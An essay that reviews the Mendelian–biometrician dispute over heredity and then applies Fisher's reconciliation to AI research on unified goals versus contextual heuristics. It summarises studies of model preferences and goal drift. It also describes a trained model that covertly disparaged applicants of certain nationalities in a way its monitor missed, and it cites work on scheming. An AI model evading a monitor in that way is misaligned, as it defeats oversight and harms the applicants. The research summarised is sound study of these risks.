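Some of the evidence for this account comes from the participants themselves. Shan reports a suggestion that the histories written in the 1970s closely follow Punnett's 1950 memoir, though he thinks the point needs more work. Accounts of the 1904 meeting vary with the source. Davis cites reports that the chairman gave up controlling the crowd and announced "Let them fight it out!", whereas *Nature* recorded only his polite remark about the value of the debate. Personal hostility explains the tone of the dispute better than its content. Pearson dismissed Johannsen's bean experiments even though Johannsen had no part in the Cambridge quarrels, and Pearson kept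 criticizing Mendelism long after Weldon's death.

Donald MacKenzie and Barry Barnes argued in 1975 that explaining the controversy required sociological factors. In *Sociobiologies in Competition* (1981), MacKenzie asked how far such factors had sustained it, both within the scientific profession and through the social uses of theories of heredity. On this account, gradual and measurable evolution suited Pearson, a eugenist who believed in planned social change led by the professional middle class, while evolution by unpredictable jumps suited Bateson, a conservative who distrusted such planning. In *Statistics in Britain, 1865–1930* (1981), MacKenzie also gave weight to training. People who had spent years learning statistics had an interest in problems that statistics could solve, and breeders in problems that required crosses.

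The argument from training is stronger than the argument from class, because Bateson admitted that he could not follow Pearson's algebra. Olby, in *The Dimensions of Scientific Controversy* (1989), doubts that class can explain the dispute between Bateson and Weldon, even if it explains the one between Bateson and Pearson. Bateson and Weldon both studied natural sciences at Cambridge, and they were friends with similar interests until they disagreed about variation. Olby also questions Barnes's attempt to link Bateson's dislike of eugenics to a traditional order based on land and religion, because Bateson owned no land, was firmly agnostic, and disagreed with the old academic elite about degrees for women.

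Eugenics did not divide the two camps neatly either. American eugenists eagerly adopted Mendelism and attributed "feeblemindedness" to a single factor. David Heron, a colleague of Pearson's and one of their sharpest critics, wrote in a pamphlet that "Mendel defectiveness" seemed to trouble them more than mental defectiveness. Fisher was a eugenist who accepted both Mendel's factors and Pearson's statistics. MacKenzie allowed that temperament and accident influenced each individual, so his claim was about groups. But each side had only a handful of people, so it is hard to see what evidence could test it.

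In 1980 Nils Roll-Hansen used the controversy as a test case for this kind of sociology, and pointed to Johannsen's efforts to persuade both sides that their approaches were compatible. Johannsen was a Dane with no stake in English class politics, and he had learned from Galton's statistics as well as from breeding. Roll-Hansen later called Johannsen's bean experiments crucial, in the sense of a crucial experiment, but they didn't settle the dispute at the time, since they changed neither Pearson's nor Yule's mind about continuous heredity.

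### Whether the parties really disagreed

In *Darwinians at War* (1992), Nordmann argues that Bateson and the biometricians had a real disagreement about how to continue Darwin's work. Most of these explanations instead assume that the participants were mistaken to consider statistics and Mendelian genetics incompatible. Historians infer this because biologists now combine the two, and they then try to explain a mistake that, according to Nordmann, nobody made.

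Nordmann finds little support in Bateson's own writings for the usual account of him as an opponent of Darwin. In 1890 Bateson said he meant "to pursue Darwin's problems and to employ Darwin's methods". In 1891 he presented discontinuous variation as a way around a difficulty in the theory of natural selection, and in his supposedly anti-Darwinian address of 1914 he still accepted that favoured races survive. He did insist that selection could not explain why species are so distinct. Galton also believed that evolution needs jumps, yet historians generally count him as a Darwinian. Bateson is excluded only if Darwinism means gradual evolution through selection of small continuous differences.

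Darwin's theory required variation but not any particular cause of it, and he admitted that calling variations chance events meant only that their causes were unknown. Pearson and Weldon took the variation as given and measured how selection acted on it. Bateson wanted to know why particular variations occur, because he thought their causes limited what was left for selection to do. With these different aims, the two sides interpreted the same material differently. Pearson's work on homotyposis treated the leaves of a tree as interchangeable, whereas Bateson insisted on separating regular differences from ordinary fluctuation. In 1902 Pearson wrote that he and Bateson did "not use the same language".

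Nordmann is persuasive about their aims, but less so when he suggests that the two views may have been incommensurable, with no common standard for comparing them. Yule and Darbishire understood both approaches well enough to see how they might fit together, and Weldon and Bateson argued in detail about the same peas. Two groups can also pursue different questions without contradicting each other. Where these two did disagree, it was over particular claims that evidence could bear on, such as whether evolution needs jumps and whether segregation occurs in all characters.

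Shan has a different objection to the idea of two rival systems. Several writers have described the dispute as a clash of paradigms, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for the shared theories, methods and examples that guide an established science. Shan replies that neither camp had anything so settled. Bateson's supporters had no agreed set of Mendelian principles in the early 1900s, and Pearson did not publish a full statement of the biometric theory of heredity until 1903. Elsewhere, de Vries was trying to fit Mendel's results into his own theory of hereditary particles, while Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri were connecting heredity to chromosomes. If Shan is right, Fisher reconciled two bodies of results, the ratios from crosses and the correlations from populations, rather than two finished theories.

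### What a model of a population may leave out

Pearson's resistance to Mendelism is hard to explain by hostility or different aims, because he came close to joining the two approaches himself. By 1904 he had accepted Mendel's basic idea for characters that fall into classes, and in 1909 he derived correlations near one-half from Mendelian assumptions. Yet he never accepted Mendelism as a general theory, whereas Fisher, who used the same statistical methods, did.

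In *Physical Models and Biological Contexts*, Morrison argues that Fisher modelled Mendelian populations on an ideal gas. Physicists can derive the pressure of a gas from the average behaviour of its many molecules, without tracking each one. Fisher himself compared the study of natural selection to the theory of gases in 1922. On Morrison's account, Fisher and Pearson differed mainly in the assumptions they used to model a population.

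Pearson's 1904 model of inheritance fixed the effect, dominance and allele frequencies of every factor, so it could predict only one value for the parent–child correlation. Fisher let all of these vary and needed only the total additive and dominance variances, V_A and V_D, which he could estimate without knowing anything about individual factors.

This explains the difference between the two derivations better than it explains Pearson's refusal. Pearson also wanted proof that segregation was general, and had little interest in a mechanism for correlations his own formula already fitted. *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* contrasts Fisher's interest in causes with Pearson's indifference to them.

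Mendelians disliked Fisher's simplifications too. The philosopher Anya Plutynski quotes Punnett's complaint that the 1918 paper dealt with "weightless elephants on frictionless surfaces". Fisher's results mostly do not depend on the details he left out about the number of factors and the size of their effects, so the complaint is largely unfair on those points. His omission of the surroundings that siblings share deserved more suspicion, because it may well have produced much of his estimate for dominance, but Punnett had not complained about that.

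### A Mendelian synthesis before 1918

Stoltzfus and Cable (2014), in *Mendelian-Mutationism*, dispute the view, common to all of these accounts, that the two sides failed to combine their ideas before Fisher. They examine the works of Bateson, de Vries, Punnett and the American geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, and conclude that early geneticists had already combined Mendelian inheritance, mutation and selection into a theory of evolution, in which mutation supplies new hereditary types and selection determines which of them spread.

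The early geneticists had rejected Darwin's view of heredity and his insistence on tiny steps, but not selection itself. Their theory also had some mathematical support. Hardy and Weinberg had shown in 1908 what happens to a Mendelian population without selection. In 1915 Punnett published a table by the mathematician H. T. J. Norton showing how many generations selection of various strengths would need to spread a Mendelian factor. By its figures, even a slight advantage could establish a new type fairly quickly by evolutionary standards.

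If this is right, the main disagreement was about what selection does. The early geneticists saw it as a sieve that kept some of the types mutation supplied. Darwin had given it a more creative role, building new forms by accumulating small differences. Stoltzfus notes in *Mutationism and the dual causation of evolutionary change* that the early geneticists allowed mutation some influence over the direction of evolution. The mid-century Modern Synthesis did not. According to Stoltzfus (2017), in *Why we don’t want another “Synthesis”*, it explained evolution by shifts in the frequencies of many alleles of small effect, with no direct role for new mutations. This was much closer to Weldon's view of evolution than to Bateson's.

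Stoltzfus and Cable make a good case that the early geneticists did not reject natural selection. But the geneticists' theory of how new types spread did not explain why brothers' heights have a correlation of about one-half. Yule and Weinberg, neither of them a leading Mendelian, had partial explanations before 1918. Fisher's synthesis connected Mendelian inheritance to the biometricians' measurements, which the earlier synthesis of Mendelism and selection had not done.

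### Weldon's lost alternative

In *Disputed Inheritance* (2023), Radick questions whether the Mendelians deserved to win. He argues that their ideas became the foundation of genetics because of how the English debate ended, not because most inheritance resembles that of Mendel's peas. Weldon thought that a hereditary element's effect depends on its context, including the other elements present and the environment. In an interview, Radick says Weldon attributed Mendel's patterns partly to Mendel's choice to select and purify his varieties until they gave sharp contrasts. Weldon thought other choices would have produced different but equally informative patterns. Radick believes that Weldon was winning the argument by 1905, and that his death left Bateson free to shape the new science around the idea that genes determine characters.

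Radick and his colleagues tried to test whether a different genetics was possible by teaching a course as it might have been if Weldon had won. The course put context and variability at the centre and treated Mendel's peas as a special case. The University of Leeds' *Gregory Radick’s “milestone” history of genetics shortlisted for Pickstone Prize* reports that students on this course became less inclined on average to see genes as destiny, while students on a traditional Mendelian course did not change.

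Endersby (2025), in *Gregory Radick, Disputed Inheritance*, praises the historical research as practically definitive but finds the teaching experiment inconclusive. The students on the Weldonian course were volunteers, mostly from philosophy, while the comparison group were first-year biologists on an accredited course. The two groups could easily have responded differently whatever the lecturers taught. Radick acknowledges flaws in the design. Even a perfect trial would show only that someone can teach Weldonian genetics today, using a century of later discoveries, and not that Weldon would have made those discoveries. Endersby also objects that Radick dismisses social explanations of Mendelism's success by stating them in forms that nobody has defended.

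Biologists disagree about Radick's book. In *Imagining a World Without Mendel* (2024), the anthropologist Marks agrees that simple Mendelian characters are special cases, especially in people. He cites tongue-rolling, which Sturtevant proposed as a Mendelian character in 1940. By 1956 Sturtevant was embarrassed about the proposal, but teachers kept using it. Marks would start from chromosomes instead, because a human egg or sperm carries 23 chromosomes, not 20,000 separately inherited genes. In *Is Mendelism wrong?* (2025), the geneticist Charlesworth accepts that Weldon was right to emphasize how variable characters are, but defends Mendel's rules and the experimental evidence for them. A contributor to the online discussion *How a scholarly spat shaped a century of genetic research* objects that Radick confuses the inheritance of genes with their expression as visible characters.

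Much of the disagreement disappears once the question of how factors are inherited is separated from the question of how they affect the body. Weldon's examples show that a factor's effect on a visible character can be indirect and variable, and later work has supported him, because an allele's effect often changes with its genetic background. But his examples do not show that a parent's two alleles fail to separate. Chromosomes also come in pairs, and a parent passes on one from each pair, so a theory of heredity that starts from chromosomes still includes segregation. Fisher needed segregation to derive his correlations, but he did not need characters as sharply defined as those of Mendel's peas. Weldon might have understood what genes do in the body better than Bateson did, but he had no rule comparable to segregation for how they pass from parent to child.

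Fisher had also learned from Weldon's critique. In his 1911 talk at Cambridge, he mentioned Weldon's odds of 16 to 1 against Mendel's results fitting so well. In 1936 he published his own analysis, in which he also found the fit suspiciously good, though he still accepted Mendel's theory as correct.

### What each side kept and gave up

As a contest for institutions, the Mendelians had won before Fisher's paper appeared. Bateson had given genetics its name, and by 1912 the field had its own journal in Britain, a research institute under his direction and a Cambridge chair held by Punnett. On heredity itself, the outcome was more even:

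| | Kept | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Biometricians | Measurements of relatives; correlation and regression; selection on small differences | The ancestral law as a basic law; the claim that segregation is limited to certain characters |
| Mendelians | Factors that pass through crosses unchanged; segregation; crosses as the test of what a parent carries | Large jumps as the main material of evolution; separate classes as the mark of inherited variation |

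The ancestral law survived as a consequence of Mendelian segregation, but without Galton's fixed fractions. Biologists had to abandon Weldon's stronger claim that ancestry changes what a parent of known genetic make-up passes on.

Large mutations also occur, and some have spread. But the Mendelians lost their argument that segregation implied evolution by jumps. Once Castle's experiments on rats and East's on tobacco had shown that constant factors could produce gradual change, a biologist could accept everything Mendel had found and still believe that evolution usually proceeds by small steps. On this question the biometricians did better than the Mendelians, at least until Stoltzfus and others reopened it.

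The leaders themselves conceded very little. The people who gave up these claims were mostly younger biologists who had no reputation invested in them.

### Five conditions for a reconciliation

Several people tried to combine the two approaches before Fisher. What their attempts lacked suggests five conditions for a reconciliation of this kind.

1. Both sets of findings survive. Some Mendelians explained continuous variation away by denying that it was inherited, and Weldon did much the same to segregation by attributing it to Mendel's choice of varieties. Either argument, if successful, would have been a victory for one side. Fisher used Mendel's segregation exactly as Mendel had described it, and he took his correlations from Pearson and Lee. The findings have to survive, but the interpretations that their discoverers put on them do not.

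2. A stated rule combines the parts. Darbishire's division of labour between the two theories was sensible, but it gave no way to calculate the results of one from the other. Bateson and Saunders came closer with their four or five pairs of alleles, though they did not say how the effects of different pairs combine. Fisher supplied a rule of addition, with a correction for dominance, so anyone who knows the factors can work out the distribution.

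3. One side's regularities are derived from the other's units. Yule showed in 1902 that Mendel's laws and ancestral heredity were consistent, but he defined the ancestral law very broadly, as the rule that predictions improve with more knowledge of ancestry. Many theories of heredity would satisfy that. He also treated Mendel's laws as a special case of the broad law. Fisher reasoned in the other direction, from segregating factors to the correlations. A derivation also shows where a regularity should fail, which a demonstration of consistency cannot do.

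4. New data can test the joint model. Yule's 1906 model was so adjustable that a good match meant little. Fisher's model made predictions for several kinds of relatives at once from a few quantities. A century later, comparisons between unrelated people contradicted his large estimate for dominance while leaving the rest of the model standing. A model that could not have lost its dominance estimate in this way would have been too flexible to support.

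5. Each side drops identifiable claims. Pearson's proposed truce of 1904 would have stopped the argument without changing anyone's view of heredity. If two schools can accept a joint theory without giving anything up, either they never disagreed or the theory is too vague to conflict with what they believed. After Fisher, it was possible to name the casualties, such as Galton's fixed fractions and the inference from segregation to jumps.

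Fisher's paper did not meet all five conditions when it appeared. It combined the findings, stated the rule and derived the correlations, but it relied mainly on measurements that Pearson and Lee had published years before. The stricter tests and most of the concessions came later.

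## One goal or many contextual heuristics in AI systems

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about what will guide the choices of highly capable systems. Some expect a unified goal, a single stable objective that explains a system's choices in all contexts. Others expect a collection of contextual heuristics, learned tendencies that influence choices only in the kinds of situation that activate them.

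Whether an AI system has one goal or many contextual heuristics affects how much developers can learn from testing it. Knowing a system's unified goal would help to predict what it does in untested situations, but if it has many contextual heuristics, good behaviour in one setting is weaker evidence of good behaviour in another.

Most of the experiments so far use large language models, which learn to predict text by training on very large collections of it. Companies then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

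### The coherence argument

The main argument for a unified goal starts from the fact that inconsistent preferences can lose an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers a cherry to an apple, a banana to a cherry, and an apple to a banana, and will pay a penny for any swap it likes. If it starts with an apple, a trader can swap the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for the apple, charging a penny each time. The agent then has its apple back but is three pence poorer, and the trader can repeat the swaps.

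An agent avoids this trap if its preferences are transitive, meaning that whenever it prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it also prefers *x* to *z*. If its preferences are also complete, it either prefers one of any two outcomes or is indifferent between them. We can then give each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. If its choices between gambles meet some further conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. For example, a gamble with an even chance of utility 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5.

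Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable AI systems would tend to remove inconsistencies from their own preferences because inconsistencies waste resources, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a similar argument. In this view, training might at first produce inconsistent preferences, but a system that could examine and modify itself would have a reason to make them consistent, and its choices would increasingly serve one utility function.

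The main objection is that having a utility function implies very little about behaviour. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history of events. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns the highest utility to histories full of twitching. Even the fruit buyer is consistent if it enjoys trading. Coherence implies a unified goal only if the utility function depends on a limited set of facts about the world and stays the same across situations. The argument about exploitation doesn't establish either condition.

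The philosopher Elliott Thornley has also questioned whether avoiding exploitation requires complete preferences. An agent that cannot rank some pairs of options can protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

### Shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory in 2022, first as an account of human values. They started from reinforcement learning, in which a reward strengthens whatever internal processes led to the rewarded action. A baby who happens to drink from a juice pouch enjoys the sugar and becomes a little more likely to reach for juice when a pouch is in sight. Rewards in other situations strengthen other tendencies. Turner and Pope call these tendencies shards, which are contextual heuristics in the sense used here.

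Several shards can be active at once. Turner and Pope compare this to bidding, in which each shard supports the kinds of plan that led to its reward in the past, and the final plan has to satisfy several shards. Shards can draw on a detailed model of the world and influence long plans, so they need not be simple reflexes.

The theory implies that an AI system trained with rewards need not pursue reward or any other single goal. A programming assistant might have one tendency to make tests pass, another to agree with the user and a third to imitate the surrounding code. These tendencies would usually work together, but an unusual request could make them conflict.

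The best evidence for shard theory is that few people or other animals seem to pursue one fixed objective in everything they do. But Bose (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compares the theory with psychological and neuroscientific accounts of learning and finds that it leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. The theory also lacks a precise mathematical form, so it is hard to say how many shards a system has or what behaviour would refute the theory.

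Supporters of the two accounts disagree most about what happens when a system can change itself. A system might detect that its heuristics interfere with one another and replace them with something closer to a utility function. Shard theorists reply that the existing heuristics would have to favour that change, and that most people would refuse a pill that turned them into maximisers of one simple quantity. However, a system that kept its heuristics might still build another system with a unified goal.

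Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming AIs contrasts "clean" and "messy" goal-directedness. In a clean system, the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, as the destination in a satellite navigation device is separate from the program that finds the route. Someone could change the goal without changing the skill. In a messy system, motivation and skill are not separate. Messiness does not rule out long-term planning, since people are messy and still train for years to become surgeons. The distinction concerns how a system is built inside, and a messy system could behave in most situations as if it had one goal.

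### Fitting a utility function to stated choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

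A model's answers to the same question can vary, so Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of each outcome as a quantity that fluctuates around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then:

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²))

Here Φ gives the share of the standard normal curve that lies below a given value. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time. The variances add because the formula assumes the two utilities fluctuate independently, as Fisher assumed for his factors.

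Larger models gave more consistent answers. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the one with the fruit, but in the largest models the probability was below 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and their choices between gambles came closer to what expected utility theory predicts. Mazeika and colleagues could partly predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, which suggests that the models represent something like them.

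This is good evidence that large models do not answer such questions at random. It also avoids the trick of the twitching robot, because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance and a model could have failed the test.

A low rate of cycles is weaker evidence for a unified goal. Many pairs of outcomes are easy to rank; almost anyone would choose a kayak over an asteroid disaster. A model that ranked such pairs sensibly but chose arbitrarily between similar outcomes would still produce few cycles in randomly chosen sets of three. The test also shows only that the model's answers to questions asked without context fit a common scale, while a unified goal has to explain its choices in other contexts too.

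Stated choices may also differ from actions. Mazeika and colleagues tested this to a limited extent by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in more than 60 per cent of cases. But naming a painting is still a statement, and the same model might behave differently if it controlled a robot in the museum.

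The most striking results were exchange rates between lives. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. To calculate these rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives and assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of the number. A small difference in utility can then imply a large exchange rate. For example, if each doubling of the number adds 0.3 to the utility, a utility gap of 1 between two countries implies an exchange rate of about ten to one.

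### The same choices in different contexts

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results held when text was translated, reworded or supplemented with unrelated material. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task. They made 1.2 million comparisons with five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two of Meta's Llama models. In one context, the model received only the question. In the other four, it had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. It could reason for several hundred words before it answered.

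One of their two experiments repeated the utility test with 50 outcomes and found that their order stayed broadly the same across contexts. The rank correlation between contexts, which is 1 when two orders are identical, averaged 0.96. But this average hides changes among similar outcomes, and about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Between the two contexts that agreed least for each model, the correlation averaged 0.71 for outcomes about human lives and 0.92 for world events such as nuclear war.

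Some of these changes would matter in a safety test. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

Exchange rates between outcomes varied more. For the median pair, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this variation must be noise, because the largest of five imperfect estimates would exceed the smallest even if the true rate never changed. For instance, a random error of about 20 per cent in each estimate would alone typically produce a ratio of about 1.6.

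In their other experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked the models to compare 15 countries on traits such as beauty and democracy, and compared the effect of context with ordinary noise. For the larger Llama model, 37 per cent of the comparisons between contexts showed a significant difference. The figure was 10 per cent when they reworded the question and 5 per cent when they changed the randomness of the model's output, which is about what chance alone would give. Context clearly affected the country rankings, but this check does not show how much of the 2.47-fold shift was noise.

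The 2.47-fold figure is also not a direct test of the claim about American and Japanese lives. Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" set at zero. Mazeika and colleagues calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. Both call the result an exchange rate, but the two can change by very different amounts.

It is also unclear whether the context changed the model's preferences or only its estimate of what a Reddit post or a school essay should contain. A journalist with steady opinions also writes differently for different readers. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they cite an April 2026 Anthropic report in which a model's choices shifted greatly depending on who asked and how. That test covered one family of models and a narrow set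 of questions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest Llama model was the least. If that pattern holds more widely, larger models could behave more consistently within each context and differ more between contexts. Five models from four companies are too few to establish such a trend.

### Random errors and longer reasoning

A model can also give different answers when the context stays the same. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated this kind of inconsistency from consistent mistakes. They divided a model's error into two parts:

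error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, while one that picks a different option each time has high variance. Hägele and colleagues defined incoherence as the variance divided by the total error.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.4, of which 0.1 is variance, and a large model has an error of 0.1, of which 0.05 is variance. The large model has half the variance, but its incoherence is 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the small one.

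Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The models were more incoherent on questions that led to longer reasoning. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

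That comparison shows that the question's difficulty is not the whole explanation, but it does not show that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. An attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

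Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of advanced AI will often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tasks had clear correct answers, and they saw no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. They warn that where such a mismatch exists, bias could dominate as models improve. People who fear an AI with a unified goal are mostly worried about that situation, which the experiments did not reproduce.

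Incoherence is also poor evidence for contextual heuristics. Suppose a model chooses option A in half of 200 trials, with 100 trials in each of two contexts. If it chooses A half the time in each context, the variation is random. If it always chooses A in the first context and never in the second, the variation comes entirely from the context, and a researcher who tested only one context would find perfect consistency. Johannsen's beans varied in both ways, with random scatter within each pure line and lasting differences between the lines' averages. Hägele and colleagues measured something like the scatter within a line. Contextual heuristics would produce differences between contexts, which Trhlik and colleagues measured.

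### Goals and distractions in agents

Language models can also work as agents, taking a series of actions instead of answering one question. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B model navigate to a marked square in a maze, and compared each move with the best possible one. Accuracy fell in larger and more cluttered mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. The agent was evidently responding to the structure of the task rather than the maze's orientation.

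In some mazes, the agent had to fetch a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The agent still collected the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually help in games. This looks like a contextual heuristic competing with the assigned goal, although the agent reached the marked square in 98.9 per cent of runs.

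An agent can also make a bad move because it has misjudged where things are. Arghal and colleagues trained a second program to reconstruct a map of the maze from the agent's internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of the agent's mistaken moves would have been correct on the reconstructed map, so many of its mistakes may have come from misjudging the maze's layout. But in an open maze two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so even a poor map would make some mistakes look correct by chance. When the researchers altered the internal activity, the agent's moves changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once. It is therefore still uncertain whether the agent uses the decoded map.

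Longer tasks can show whether an agent keeps to its goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent told to manage a fund and maximise profit, while other messages pressed it to invest in companies with low emissions. They scored drift from 0 (all the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal) to 1 (all of it in the opposing stocks). GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted, while the newer models stayed at or near 0 for all 30 rounds.

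Menon and colleagues then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 rounds and had newer models continue from its history. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure before, now drifted further from the assigned goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it. In a harder version with a longer history, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but did not sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited.

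In another experiment, the researchers changed the instructed goal from profit to low emissions after 15 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before when it ran without extended reasoning, but usually switched when it could reason at length. Longer reasoning helped here, but it was associated with greater inconsistency in the experiments of Hägele and colleagues. The results are compatible because tracking a goal is a different task from answering a hard question the same way every time.

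The results on drift count against the idea that these agents adopt an assigned goal and pursue it whatever else they read. They are weaker evidence about whether the agents have goals of their own, because an agent with its own unified goal might follow instructions only while doing so served that goal. Arghal and colleagues make the similar point that a system with the wrong goal could still behave well when good behaviour was useful to it.

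### Why both accounts can fit the same behaviour

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that psychologists who study animals have long faced this problem. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden once it is let out. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. One way to find out is to watch what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, learned habit becomes the more likely explanation.

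Smith and colleagues describe a language model whose behaviour is similarly ambiguous. Researchers trained it to summarise loan applications, rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitoring program did not detect. The model may have planned to deceive the monitor, or training may have strengthened a habit that happened to work.

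The results from language models leave similar room for two explanations:

| Behaviour | Explanation with a unified goal | Explanation with contextual heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated values change between a news article and a Reddit post | The model always aims to write what its readers expect | Each kind of writing activates different tendencies |
| The agent collects a useless key | It aims only for the marked square, but wrongly believes that the key may help | The sight of a key activates a tendency to collect it |
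| The agent buys profitable stocks but keeps the inherited ones | It aims for profit, but misunderstands which money it may use | It has a tendency for investing new money and none for reviewing old holdings |
| The agent resists pressure to abandon profit | It is pursuing profit | It has a tendency to follow its first instructions in settings like this one |

Some of these explanations are more natural than others, but none conflicts with the behaviour beside it. A list of heuristics with one entry for each tested context can reproduce any set of results, and so can a single utility function if it can depend on the context as well as the outcome. More tests of the same kind make the list or the function longer without favouring either.

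To separate the accounts, researchers need a new situation in which the accounts predict different actions. They could tell the agent in the maze plainly that the key opens nothing. An agent that had only been mistaken about the key should then stop making detours, while one with a strong tendency to collect keys should continue. Menon and colleagues did something similar when they stated more explicitly that the fund's existing stocks were part of the budget. GPT-5-mini, which had struggled to follow the goal perfectly after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, then consistently followed it perfectly. Most of the other models improved only slightly or not at all.

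Even such a test is decisive only if both sides commit to their predictions beforehand. Otherwise, a supporter of the unified goal can always explain away an unfavorable result by supposing that the agent held another mistaken belief, and a supporter of contextual heuristics can always do so by adding another heuristic.

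## Whether the two accounts of AI motivation can be reconciled in Fisher's way

Fisher showed that discrete factors could produce smooth variation, although many biologists had treated the two as rival accounts of heredity. Similarly, an AI system might have many contextual heuristics whose combined effect looks like a unified goal. If so, consistent choices would not be evidence against heuristics.

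No published work appears to compare the two accounts of AI motivation with the dispute over heredity, so the argument that follows has had no critics. Some writers have borrowed from biology for related purposes. The essay *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who compare gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step during training, to natural selection. They point out that evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people use contraception. The essay argues that gradient descent is more like selective breeding. A blog post, *Fruit of Preterition*, takes an equation for how selection changes a population's average traits and applies it to how networks learn. Both discuss how training changes a system, but neither addresses whether many heuristics could add up to one goal.

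### A toy model of many heuristics

Suppose a system's heuristics vote on whether to take a single action, such as checking with the user before spending money. Each heuristic votes for the action in half of all contexts, and the system takes the action if more than 35 per cent of the heuristics vote for it. These numbers are invented, and the model is only meant to show what combining many heuristics can do.

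With four independent heuristics, the system needs at least two votes to act. Of the 16 equally likely voting patterns, one has no votes in favour and four have only one, so the system acts in the other 11, or 69 per cent of contexts. With a hundred independent heuristics, it needs 36 votes. The average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so 36 is almost three standard deviations below the average, and the system acts in 99.8 per cent of contexts. An observer could easily conclude that the system had a fixed aim, though each heuristic supports the action only half the time.

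The result depends heavily on independence. If *n* heuristics have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the variance of the share of votes in favour is:

variance = (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / 4*n*

| Heuristics | Correlation | Standard deviation of the share in favour | Contexts in which the system acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 25 points | 69% |
| 100 | 0 | 5 points | 99.8% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 16.5 points | about 82% |
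| Unlimited | 0.1 | 15.8 points | about 83% |

The last two rows use a normal approximation. Even with a correlation of just 0.1 between them, a hundred heuristics are only as steady as about nine independent ones, and adding more hardly helps. Real heuristics would probably be correlated, because they come from the same training and respond to the same context.

The heuristics must also lean the same way. In the example the lean comes from the voting rule, since the action needs only 35 per cent of the votes and half is more than enough. Suppose the system needs a majority instead. If each of a hundred independent heuristics favours the action in 65 per cent of contexts, the system still acts in well over 99 per cent of them. But if half of the heuristics favour it in 65 per cent of contexts and the other half in 35 per cent, the system acts in only about 46 per cent.

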